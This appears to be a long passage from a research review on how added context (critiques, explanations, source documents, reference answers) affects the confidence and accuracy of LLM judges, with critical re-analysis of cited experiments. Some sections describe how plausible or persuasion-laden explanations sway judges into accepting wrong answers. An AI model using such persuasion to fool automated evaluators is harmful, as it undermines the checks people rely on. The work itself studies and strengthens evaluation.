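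The score can also reward a bad threshold. Widening the margin from 10 to 15 points adds 127 verdicts to GPT-4.1's bands, presumably almost all with confidence between 85% and 90%. Of these, 69 were right, or 54%, barely better than guessing. The TH-Score still rises from 7.55 to 7.88, because additional coverage counts in a judge's favour as long as accuracy exceeds 50%. The formula also doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so verdicts that are right 83% of the time earn the same score whether the judge was 91% or 99% confident in them. The TH-Score therefore measures how useful confident verdicts are, and it can't replace ECE or the gap as a measure of calibration.

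### Competing answers

The simplest context to give a judge is a second answer for comparison. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on rating one answer from 0 to 9 and on comparing two. On the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the average token probability of the verdict was 65% for ratings and 80% for comparisons. For GPT-4o, it was 42% for ratings and 70% for comparisons.

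Xie and colleagues suggest that judges are more confident in comparisons because a comparison gives them a reference point. But a rating has ten possible values and a comparison has only three (either answer, or a tie), so the probability is split among fewer options. A judge split evenly between a 7 and an 8 gives each a token probability of about 50%, even if it is certain that the answer is good. There are also no matching accuracy figures, so we can't tell whether the higher confidence was justified.

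In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) drew on research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternative answers. Nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and QwQ-32B, answered factual questions and stated their confidence. They then saw the same questions with four options: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had written. The models were answering questions, not judging other models' answers.

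On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 8% to 47% and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.32. Both measures improved for all nine models on this set.

GPT-4o was told that one of the options was right, which makes the task much easier, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that showing alternatives corrects overconfidence. If GPT-4o had got the same 35% of questions right as it did without options and guessed the rest, it would have been right 51% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 22 points higher, and that difference must come from recognising answers it couldn't recall or ruling out wrong ones.

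The gap between confidence and accuracy closed mainly because accuracy rose while confidence hardly moved. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives a rough estimate of mean confidence, which fell from about 80% to 77% for GPT-4o and from about 83% to 79% for GPT-4o mini, but rose from about 70% to 79% for Llama 4 Scout. Considering alternatives may still have lowered confidence by making the models doubt themselves, since an easier task should raise confidence and the two effects could have cancelled out. The experiment can't separate these effects because the options and the easier format always came together.

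A better test would fix the answer before measuring confidence. The model would answer the open question, or a judge would be given one answer to assess, and it would then state its confidence with and without seeing the wrong alternatives. If the verdict stayed fixed, accuracy could not change, so any change in confidence would come from the alternatives.

On TriviaQA, an easier set, seeing the options slightly raised ECE for two models, from 0.07 to 0.08 for GPT-4o and from 0.03 to 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. Chhikara thinks the options inflated their confidence. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's ECE, because the model was wrong on only 4.5% of these questions. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most 4.5 of its 8.3 points of ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. Underconfidence would result if accuracy rose while confidence stayed the same.

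### Verdicts and critiques from other judges

A judge can also see what other judges decided and why. Tian and colleagues built a "fuser", a model that reads the question, both answers, and each judge's verdict, confidence and explanation, then gives its own verdict and confidence. The prompt told it to care more about the quality of the explanations than about the confidence scores. Twelve models took turns as the fuser on the 350 JudgeBench pairs. These are seven of them:

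| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy as fuser | ECE alone | ECE as fuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 85% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 83% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 82% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 80% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 69% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Ten of the 12 models were better calibrated as fusers, when they read the critiques, than alone. Only four fusers were more accurate than a majority vote of the judges, which was right 80% of the time with an ECE of 0.11. The best voting rule, which gave more weight to more certain judges, reached 82% accuracy and an ECE of 0.08, and only Qwen3-235B and o3-mini beat it on both accuracy and ECE.

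Even so, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose by 27 points, while its mean confidence, estimated as before, rose from about 88% to 93%, so the context effect on the gap (confidence minus accuracy) was about −22 points. GPT-4o's confidence also rose by about 5 points, but its accuracy didn't change, which is the pattern Oskamp found in people. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell while its confidence stayed roughly constant.

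The fusers' disagreements with the majority explain much of this. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly 34 times and incorrectly 12 times, a net gain of 22 verdicts. GPT-4o overruled it correctly 6 times and incorrectly 112 times, losing the benefit of a panel that was 80% accurate. Sieck and Arkes's participants did much the same when they overruled a good equation.

Tian and colleagues credit the critiques for the gains, but they didn't test a fuser that saw only the verdicts. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the critiques added beyond the verdicts, or whether they led some fusers to reject a correct majority.

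Votes can also go into a formula instead of a prompt. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) weights each judge by its record on labelled items. A judge that is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.39 for 80%, 0.85 for 70%, 0.41 for 60% and 0 for 50%. Suppose the 80% and 60% judges prefer answer A and the 70% judge prefers B. The sum is 1.39 + 0.41 − 0.85 = 0.95 in favour of A, which corresponds to a 72% probability that A is better. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer and is as informative as a 70% judge's vote.

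The formula assumes that judges err independently. Judges trained on similar data often don't, so the formula counts the same mistake several times and produces overconfident probabilities. On JudgeBench, weighting all 38 judges this way gave an accuracy of 74% and an ECE of 0.26, while using only the best three gave 80% and 0.23. Li therefore adds a second step that fits a curve from raw probabilities to observed outcomes on labelled items. After this step, the full panel reportedly did better than the best five judges. In theory it should, because an extra vote can't worsen the expected Brier score of someone who knows exactly how reliable every judge is.

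However, the reported results are too good to take at face value. After the correction, the full panel's average log loss on JudgeBench was 0.016, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. Votes that picked the right answer 70% to 80% of the time seem too inaccurate to support that. One possible cause is that the right answer had the same code in every pair, so the fitted curve could predict that code whatever the votes were. Until someone checks this, the advice to keep weak judges rests mainly on the theory.

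### Whose answer it is

Context can change a model's confidence without adding evidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer either in the assistant's turn of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence that the answer was correct.

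The experiment measured confidence in all four options of each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for six open-weight models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points for the probability of the token "true", 18 points for a stated percentage and 27 points for a choice among seven verbal labels. Exactly one option in four is correct however the answers are presented, so accuracy can't change, and the whole rise in confidence is an effect of context on the gap between confidence and accuracy.

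Since the four options exclude one another, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for the model's own. The models were overconfident in both cases, and more so when the answer looked like their own. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods. The difference varied greatly among the open-weight models. With verbal labels, it was under 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46 points for Qwen3 30B.

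Some extra trust in one's own answer is reasonable, because a competent model's choice is evidence that the answer is right. That reasoning didn't apply here, because the researchers had presented every option, right or wrong, as the model's own answer. But the models were also overconfident in answers they had generated themselves on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ECE for the "true" token was on average 0.14 higher when these answers appeared in the assistant's turn. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" against "the answer"), so the position of the text may not account for the whole difference.

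Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite bias, making models more confident in the user's answers. As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. They tested this on answers to questions, not on judges' verdicts. It should be easy to try on judges, though, because the usual prompt asks for a verdict and a confidence level in the same reply, so the judge is rating its own verdict.

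Experiments on context should keep attribution fixed. If a critique appears in the judge's own turn in one condition and in the user's message in another, a difference in confidence may be unrelated to the critique's content.

### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

All these signals depend on what a judge writes or how its output varies. Radharapu and colleagues instead estimated confidence from the numbers inside the model, with a linear probe. It works as follows:

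1. The judge compares two answers, reasons in writing, describes its uncertainty and gives a verdict.
2. The researchers record the model's activations at the last token. These form a vector h of several thousand numbers, taken from a layer near the middle of the model.
3. They label the verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. From many such examples, they fit a weight for each number and a constant, so that the estimate w · h + b has the lowest possible Brier score against the labels.
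5. For a new verdict, they compute the same weighted sum and use it as the confidence.

The estimate requires no change to the judge and needs one run, compared with the ten used for sampling confidence. The tests covered eight judges: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen 32B, one version of each of those three fine-tuned for judging, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers trained the probes on about 23,000 answer pairs, some labelled by correctness and some by human preference. On new pairs labelled by correctness, the six Llama and Qwen judges other than Scout had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.08 with the probe and between 0.07 and 0.21 with stated confidence. On JudgeBench, which was not used in training, their ECE was between 0.05 and 0.14 with the probe and between 0.11 and 0.26 with stated confidence.

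The probes were much less effective at finding errors. Their AUROC on JudgeBench was between 0.52 and 0.71, usually only one or two points higher than stated confidence, and for GPT-OSS-20B it was lower than stated confidence. The probes mainly corrected the scale of the confidence, so they give little help to a user deciding which verdicts to check.

The probes also did badly on RewardBench, where the judges are right more often. All eight judges had a higher ECE with the probe than with stated confidence. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.19 with the probe and 0.02 with stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and argue that this suits uses in which a wrong verdict has serious consequences. That is a fair defence of underconfidence, but the result also shows that a probe fitted to harder comparisons can be badly calibrated on easier ones.

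This is a serious problem for experiments on context. A good reference answer makes a hard comparison easy, so a probe trained without references might give too low a confidence estimate, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the reference had made the judge underconfident. A misleading critique could cause the opposite error by shifting the activations towards those that usually accompany a correct verdict, which would raise the probe's estimate while accuracy fell. Radharapu and colleagues tested new benchmarks but not added context, so the size of either error is unknown.

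Fitting the probe to labelled verdicts that the judge gave with the same kind of context would reduce the risk, but each kind of context would need new labels. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, so people who use a closed model such as GPT-5.2 through its provider's interface can't use one.

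## LLM judges given explanations of the prediction they are judging

Tian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the content of the critiques helped their fusers or whether any critique would have helped as much. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities for written explanations of a forecast. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge an energy-forecasting model with and without explanations. They concluded that explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate, and that the presence of text mattered more than its content, though their detailed results support only part of this.

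### The forecasts and what the judges saw

The forecasting model predicted how much electricity a household near Paris would use in the coming week. Its nine inputs were consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. The forecasts covered 60 weeks in 2009 and 2010. A judge saw one forecast at a time, estimated whether its error would be small (under 5%), medium (5% to 15%), large (15% to 30%) or very large (30% or more), and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

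The first experiment varied how much else the judge saw. At baseline it had only the forecast, the inputs and a description of the data. In other conditions it also had one or both of the following:

- Feature attributions, calculated with a method called SHAP, which splits a prediction into the amount that each input added to or subtracted from a base value.
- Metrics of the forecasting model's past performance, such as its average error of about 21 kWh.

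In the fullest condition, the judge had both of these and a written explanation of up to 200 words.

For the week of 9 November 2009, the model forecast 175 kWh. SHAP started from a base of 177 kWh, added 24 for the time of year, subtracted 14 for consumption six weeks earlier and 12 for the previous week, and made smaller adjustments for the other inputs. GPT-4o restated the main figures in plain language and ended its explanation with the advice "You can reasonably trust the prediction", within a margin of 25 kWh. The household used 208 kWh, 33 kWh more than forecast, an error just inside the "large" class.

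GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote an explanation for every week, and each judged both sets. The method came from an earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (2026), which found that explanations written this way scored well for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. But each explanation summarized attributions and metrics that the judge already had, so it contained no new evidence about the size of the error, though it might have helped a judge that had trouble reading the numbers.

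### More information and more confidence

| Information given to the judge | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.8% | 3.33 | 3.46 | 3.14 |
| Attributions | 38.3% | 3.41 | 3.49 | 3.30 |
| Metrics | 39.2% | 3.50 | 3.48 | 3.53 |
| Attributions and metrics | 41.7% | 3.81 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Attributions, metrics and explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 | 3.90 | 3.94 |

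None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The judges were also bad at the task. Errors were medium in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge that always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time. The poor performance may be partly due to the prompt, which included an instruction not to default to a "safe" middle answer.

The judges' confidence rose mostly before they saw the explanation. Attributions and metrics together raised it by 0.48, and the explanation added 0.11, which was not significant (p = .62). Confidence in wrong verdicts rose by 0.44, of which 0.36 came from attributions and metrics. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judges become more confident when given numbers than when given prose explanations.

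The explanation also didn't make the judges less accurate, although the table seems to show that it did. Lukassen and colleagues counted replies they couldn't parse as errors, and these were more common with the explanation (38 of 240) than with attributions and metrics alone (13 of 120). Among the replies they could parse, accuracy was 46.5% with the explanation and 46.7% without it.

Lukassen and colleagues emphasise that confidence rose even in wrong verdicts, but it rose almost twice as much in right ones, by 0.80. At baseline the judges had been more confident when wrong. They measure this with Somers' D, a rank correlation that converts directly into AUROC. The AUROC was 0.35 at baseline, 0.49 with attributions and metrics, and 0.52 when the explanation was added. In a separate regression, confidence tracked accuracy significantly better with all three than at baseline (p = .008). With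 the extra information, the judges were no longer more confident when wrong, though an AUROC of 0.52 is hardly better than random.

Whether the judges became more overconfident depends on how the five-level confidence scale converts to percentage points. Between the baseline and the condition with attributions and metrics, accuracy rose by 6 percentage points and confidence by about half a level. If each level represents 25 percentage points, confidence rose by about 12 and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by about 6. If each level represents 10, confidence rose by about 5 and the gap narrowed slightly. The judges' prompt didn't define the levels, so neither conversion is clearly wrong. Asking the judges for a probability would have avoided this problem.

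The experiment didn't find that explanations improved accuracy, but it didn't rule out a benefit either. With 60 weeks, the 95% interval for the explanation's effect on the odds of a right verdict ran from 0.47 to 1.48, or from roughly halving the odds to raising them by half. For a week on which a judge would otherwise have a 42% chance of being right, the interval corresponds to a chance of 25% to 51%. Lukassen and colleagues would have called the effect negligible if 95% of the estimated probability fell within a narrow range around zero, but only 35% did when they compared the fullest condition with the baseline.

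### Explanations written for a different week

In the second experiment, all judges had the attributions and metrics. Some also received the explanation for the week in question, and others received a placebo, an explanation written for a different week.

| | No explanation | Right week | Different week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Mean confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
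| Mean confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| Mean confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

Real explanations raised confidence significantly this time (p = .002), although the rise of 0.14 is hardly larger than the 0.11 in the first experiment. Both results are consistent with a small true effect. The difference between the placebo and no explanation just missed significance (p = .051), and the difference between the placebo and real explanations was not significant either (p = .12). Lukassen and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges responded to the presence of text, but the data would also fit a placebo with half the effect of a real explanation, or less.

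The two judges also behaved differently. Real explanations raised DeepSeek-R1's confidence by 0.28 and the placebo raised it by 0.09, so the content of the explanations seems to have affected its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence didn't change with real explanations and rose by 0.09 with the placebo. Averaging the two judges' results makes real and placebo explanations appear to have almost the same effect, although their effects differed for each judge.

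The judges gave a confidence of 3 in 16% of verdicts with the mismatched placebo explanations, compared with 6% with real ones, so they seem to have noticed a problem in some cases. But they gave the maximum confidence of 5 in 15 placebo verdicts, compared with two for real explanations, and only two of those 15 were right. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a mismatched explanation made the judges warier in some cases and far too sure in others.

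The placebo also contained relevant information. The forecasting model's metrics were the same every week, so an explanation for any week could correctly describe the model's typical error. GPT-4o's advice to trust the forecast would also still make sense when moved to another week. A judge could have become more confident by following this advice, which would be a response to the explanation's content. A better placebo would leave out every statement about reliability, and a further condition could include only those statements.

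### Two tests of understanding

The next two experiments tested whether explanations helped the judges understand the forecasting model. In the third experiment, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%. They were right 53% of the time without the explanation and 58% with it, but the difference was not significant. Their confidence was about 4.0 either way, but it distinguished right from wrong predictions better with the explanation (AUROC 0.63) than without it (0.54).

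In the fourth, each judge studied five past weeks and their outcomes, with or without explanations, and then judged a new week that had no explanation. Accuracy was 40% after seeing explanations and 36% otherwise, again not a significant difference, and mean confidence was 3.57 in both cases. If explanations do raise confidence, the judge may need to see them while giving its verdict.

Other experiments suggest that explanations can help when they contain new information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models explained their own answers, and other models used the explanations to predict how the first models would behave on related inputs. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They could reveal what a model had relied on, unlike the energy explanations, which repeated numbers already shown.

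An explanation may also fail to help because the judge ignored it. But judges can respond to irrelevant text, since a judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) flagged more errors when it received another item's source document. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that language models could often predict another model's outputs from the task description alone. A test that uses an LLM in place of a human reader can therefore fail to show that an explanation would help someone who knows less.

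### Corrupted inputs

The fifth experiment produced the clearest effect on accuracy. The researchers replaced past consumption with abnormally low values in the cold season and abnormally high ones in the warm season, then reran the forecasting model and SHAP on these inputs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote new explanations, and the judges then assessed whether each forecast was reliable.

| Inputs | Explanation | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
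|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 95.0% | 3.98 |
| Normal | Yes | 98.3% | 3.99 |
| Corrupted | No | 30.0% | 3.82 |
| Corrupted | Yes | 15.0% | 3.89 |

Explanations reduced the share of corrupted forecasts that the judges flagged as unreliable from 30% to 15%, while confidence hardly changed. Almost all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, whose rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o flagged only 3 of 60 corrupted forecasts without explanations and 1 of 120 with them, so its rate could not have fallen much.

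Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the models writing the explanations rationalised the bad inputs. The models had enough general knowledge to notice that a household's winter consumption was implausibly low, but they described the misleading attributions as if these made sense. The prompt had asked them to explain the forecast and how far to trust it, but not to check the inputs.

The explanations seem to have made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, which is correct for normal inputs and wrong for corrupted ones. In the paper's fitted model, explanations multiplied the odds of a "reliable" verdict by about 3.3 for normal inputs and 3.1 for corrupted ones. The estimate for normal inputs is imprecise because the judges made only ten errors on them in total. Still, this simpler account fits the results without assuming that the explanations were especially good at hiding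 anomalies. Showing judges the corrupted inputs with an explanation from a normal week would help to separate the two accounts.

### Fluent text as a cue to credibility

Lukassen and colleagues propose that confidence rises because judges treat fluent text as a cue to credibility without checking it against the data. They present this as a tentative hypothesis borrowed from psychology, where Ellen Langer and colleagues argued in 1978 that people often accept a justification that contains no information. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) shows a similar pattern in human readers of AI explanations. The explanations raised the confidence of 28 people from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%.

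The energy experiments never varied fluency, so they can't test the hypothesis directly. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. LLM judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct, sometimes with access to the answering model's reasoning. The experimenters inserted four true but irrelevant statements into this reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days. When the statements came at the start, the share of answers accepted fell from 49% to 18% for GPT-4o and from 24% to 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 97% to 93% for Llama 3 8B.

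This shows that most judges are sensitive to the coherence of what they read, but it doesn't show that they are gullible. A stray remark about the Earth's orbit is a reasonable sign that the model that produced it went wrong. Both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted far fewer answers with the disrupted reasoning than with no reasoning, so they treated it as evidence against the answer. Tu and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean accepting wrong answers. They measured which answers the judges accepted, so a judge's confidence in its own verdict could have moved either way.

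The unaltered reasoning had opposite effects on weak and strong judges. On a set of questions that Qwen3 8B had mostly answered wrongly, the same model acting as judge accepted 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of them without the reasoning and 8% with it, and its overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. But Claude also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. It had become more sceptical of correct and wrong answers alike, which raised its accuracy because 77% of the answers were wrong. At the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74% if half the answers had been correct. Tu and colleagues instead see the result as a strong judge making good use of the reasoning.

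### Tests with newer judges

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the energy experiments with judges newer than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as of October 2026. The closest test is in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its 14 judges, which included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the explanations and the answers, of which 84 were correct and 96 incorrect. The judges rated each answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct.

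Without explanations, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers and 23% of the correct ones. With a plain explanation, they rejected 30% and 13%. The judges were more willing to accept any answer when given an explanation, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because accepting more correct answers largely offset accepting more wrong ones. This resembles the shift towards "reliable" in the energy experiment, and in both cases the harm is visible only when researchers report the two kinds of item separately.

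The four verdicts also give a rough measure of confidence. On the wrong answers, 60% of verdicts were "definitely" one way or the other, both without explanations and with plain ones. By this measure, confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell by nearly 13 points. The explanations mainly moved firm verdicts from one side to the other. Of the wrong answers that a judge had rated definitely incorrect, it rated between 36% and 39% acceptable when given a plausible explanation.

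Cai and colleagues also tested two placebos and found that fluent text made judges more likely to accept an answer only if it supported that specific answer. A generic passage about examining the image carefully, which supported no particular answer, made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers. An explanation for a different question made all 14 judges more likely to reject answers, including many correct ones. Explanations rewritten with 41 persuasion techniques, from flattery to threats, were no more effective on average than plain ones.

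This doesn't necessarily contradict the energy result. A mismatched explanation gives a judge an obvious reason to reject the answer it accompanies, but no obvious reason to choose one error class over another. A judge can also reject answers more often while being more confident, since it can be very sure that an answer is wrong. The energy placebo test measured the judge's confidence in its verdict, while the image placebo tests measured which verdict it gave. An experiment that recorded both, with a stated probability and a placebo that contained no reassurance, would be more informative than either.

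Newer models varied in how well they resisted explanations. A plain explanation lowered GPT-5.4's rejection of wrong answers from 35% to 27%, but raised it from 62% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28% to 39% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second dataset, however, Luna became more accepting. Cai and colleagues ran these models with reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning. Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasion. On a set of easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

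Small changes to the prompt helped some judges. Across ten judges, telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter compared with explanations alone, and telling them to work out the answer first raised it by 13%. The conservative instruction more than offset the effect of the explanations for Gemma 3 12B, but did not help InternVL3.5 8B.

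## LLM judges given the source document or a reference answer

The explanations in the energy experiments mostly repeated numbers the judges already had, but a source document can contain the only evidence that an answer is wrong. AI systems often summarise articles or answer from retrieved passages, and a judge that hasn't read the source can only assess whether the output looks plausible.

### Errors that only the source reveals

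*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by Nitish Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho, gives an example. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The AI system found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to work out a figure. Human annotators marked this reply as contradicting the passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 to $500. An LLM judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the price range.

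Without the passages, the judge had no sound basis for flagging the reply, which is wrong if the passages give a price and right if they don't. A judge given only the reply has the same input in both cases, so apart from random variation it gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. A more capable judge has the same limit, because even if it can estimate the cost of a house extension, it can't determine what these three passages contained.

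A judge without the source can still be calibrated if its confidence matches how often similar replies are justified. It becomes overconfident if it treats careful wording as further evidence. With the source passages, it could be right nearly every time, and a large rise in its confidence would then be correct.

### How much the source adds

Kumar and colleagues measured this by running the same judges on the same items with and without the material that the output had to respect, keeping the rest of the prompt and the settings fixed. Their seven public datasets cover tasks including question answering, summarization, translation, instruction following and arithmetic. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. Most of the experiments used only Gemini.

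The clearest results come from three LLM judges tested on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document raised scores by about 20 points, while the judges differed from one another by about 2 points. Scores rose in all eleven parts of the collection, and the share of supported claims wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%.

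A second dataset, RAGTruth, contains AI answers in which annotators marked the incorrect passages. On it, Opus without the source had an F1 score of 0.217, while Gemini with the source scored 0.336. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged text that is wrong.

The paper measures how context changes the judges' accuracy but not their confidence, so it can't show how the gap between the two changed. The LLM-AggreFact result does limit the possibilities. Half of the sampled claims were supported, so balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and Gemini's rose by 22 points, from 57.5% to 79.5%. The gap could have widened only if mean confidence rose by more than 22 points, which is impossible for a judge that was already more than 78% confident without the document. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B were probably close to 89% confident on JudgeBench with no added context, and a judge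 that confident could only have become less overconfident here. A judge that reported 55% confidence because it realised it couldn't check the claims could still have become overconfident once it saw the document. Gemini gave three verdicts on each claim, so their agreement would give a rough estimate of its confidence from existing data.

The source helped much less on some other tasks. Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues in HaluEval and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. In translations from English, access to the English text lowered the share of errors found, by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian. Context is most likely to cause overconfidence in these cases, because even a small rise in confidence would exceed the gain in accuracy.

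Missing context does more damage when a system acts on the judge's verdicts. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised their own responses after Gemini criticised them, and a program checked whether the revisions met the instructions. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision, 70% after feedback from a judge that had seen only the response, and 88% after feedback from a judge that had also seen the instructions. Models told to revise without any feedback met 87%. Few real judges see only the response, but hiding just the formatting and similar requirements still lowered the score by 8 points on a smaller sample. In another run, acting on only the most severe complaint reduced the loss from 10 points to 4. A judge that was more confident in its correct complaints than in its wrong ones would make it easier to choose which ones to act on.

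This paper warrants caution because it is a company preprint and its authors recorded their predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm that the predictions came before the results. Of the 81 prediction clauses they tested, 32 met their thresholds and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the theory's numerical predictions failed, but the basic comparisons with and without the source generally held up.

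Some of the scores also depend on how a program matches a judge's complaint to a marked error. On RAGTruth, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when a small language model did the matching. Under a stricter rule based on overlap with the quoted text, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. A judge gets credit under this rule for quoting the erroneous text even if its complaint doesn't identify what is wrong with it, which favours a judge that quotes almost everything. The LLM-AggreFact figures don't have this problem because each verdict is compared directly with a human label.

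### Reference answers for summaries and for factual questions

Many developers already have a reference answer, an output known to be good, for every test item. It is shorter than the source and seems to serve the same purpose. Kumar and colleagues tested whether it does on FRANK, a set of news summaries with a human label for each sentence. Gemini checked 632 sentences, about half of them wrong, when given the article, a correct human-written summary, both, or neither. The share of errors found with the reference alone can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

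| Shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the reference along with the article raised the share of errors it found by 9 percentage points, but also raised the false alarm rate from 31% to 70%. The judge seemed to check the sentences mainly against the reference. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores.

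The likely reason is that an article has many acceptable summaries. A reference might mention a company's profits and omit its job cuts. If the summary under review correctly reports the job cuts, a judge that treats the reference as the evidence will flag that sentence, even though the article supports it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges may favour the reference because two short texts are easier to compare than a sentence and a long article, although they didn't test this. Describing the reference in the prompt as one of many acceptable summaries might reduce the problem.

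Because the two kinds of sentence were almost equally common, the reference lowered ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. If Gemini's confidence stayed the same, the gap between its confidence and accuracy grew by the same amount, and a correct summary that seemed to confirm the errors it flagged could easily have made it more confident. Since the reference also changed the rate of false alarms, anyone who corrects scores for a judge's error rates, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes, has to re-estimate those rates after changing the context.

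Reference answers helped on questions with one right answer. Gemini judged 500 pairs of correct and invented answers from HaluEval. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the supporting text raised accuracy by 5 points. Some of this advantage is trivial, because the correct answers repeat the reference and the judge only has to recognise the match. But the reference also raised the share of invented answers that Gemini caught, from 85% to 88%. This comparison was exploratory, though two further runs gave consistent results.

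Even for factual questions, a list of reference answers can be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references produced 66 verdicts that were too strict and only 5 that were too lenient, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. For 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators considered factually correct, LLM judges gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 with only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 with retrieved facts. The researchers picked these 26 answers because the references had failed on them, so the comparison overstates the advantage of facts on ordinary items. Since most of the errors in the full set were wrongly strict verdicts, a judge can be highly confident that an answer matching a reference is right, but should be less confident that a non-matching answer is wrong.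 A judge that is equally sure of both verdicts will be overconfident mainly when it rejects answers.

### When the judge already has an answer in mind

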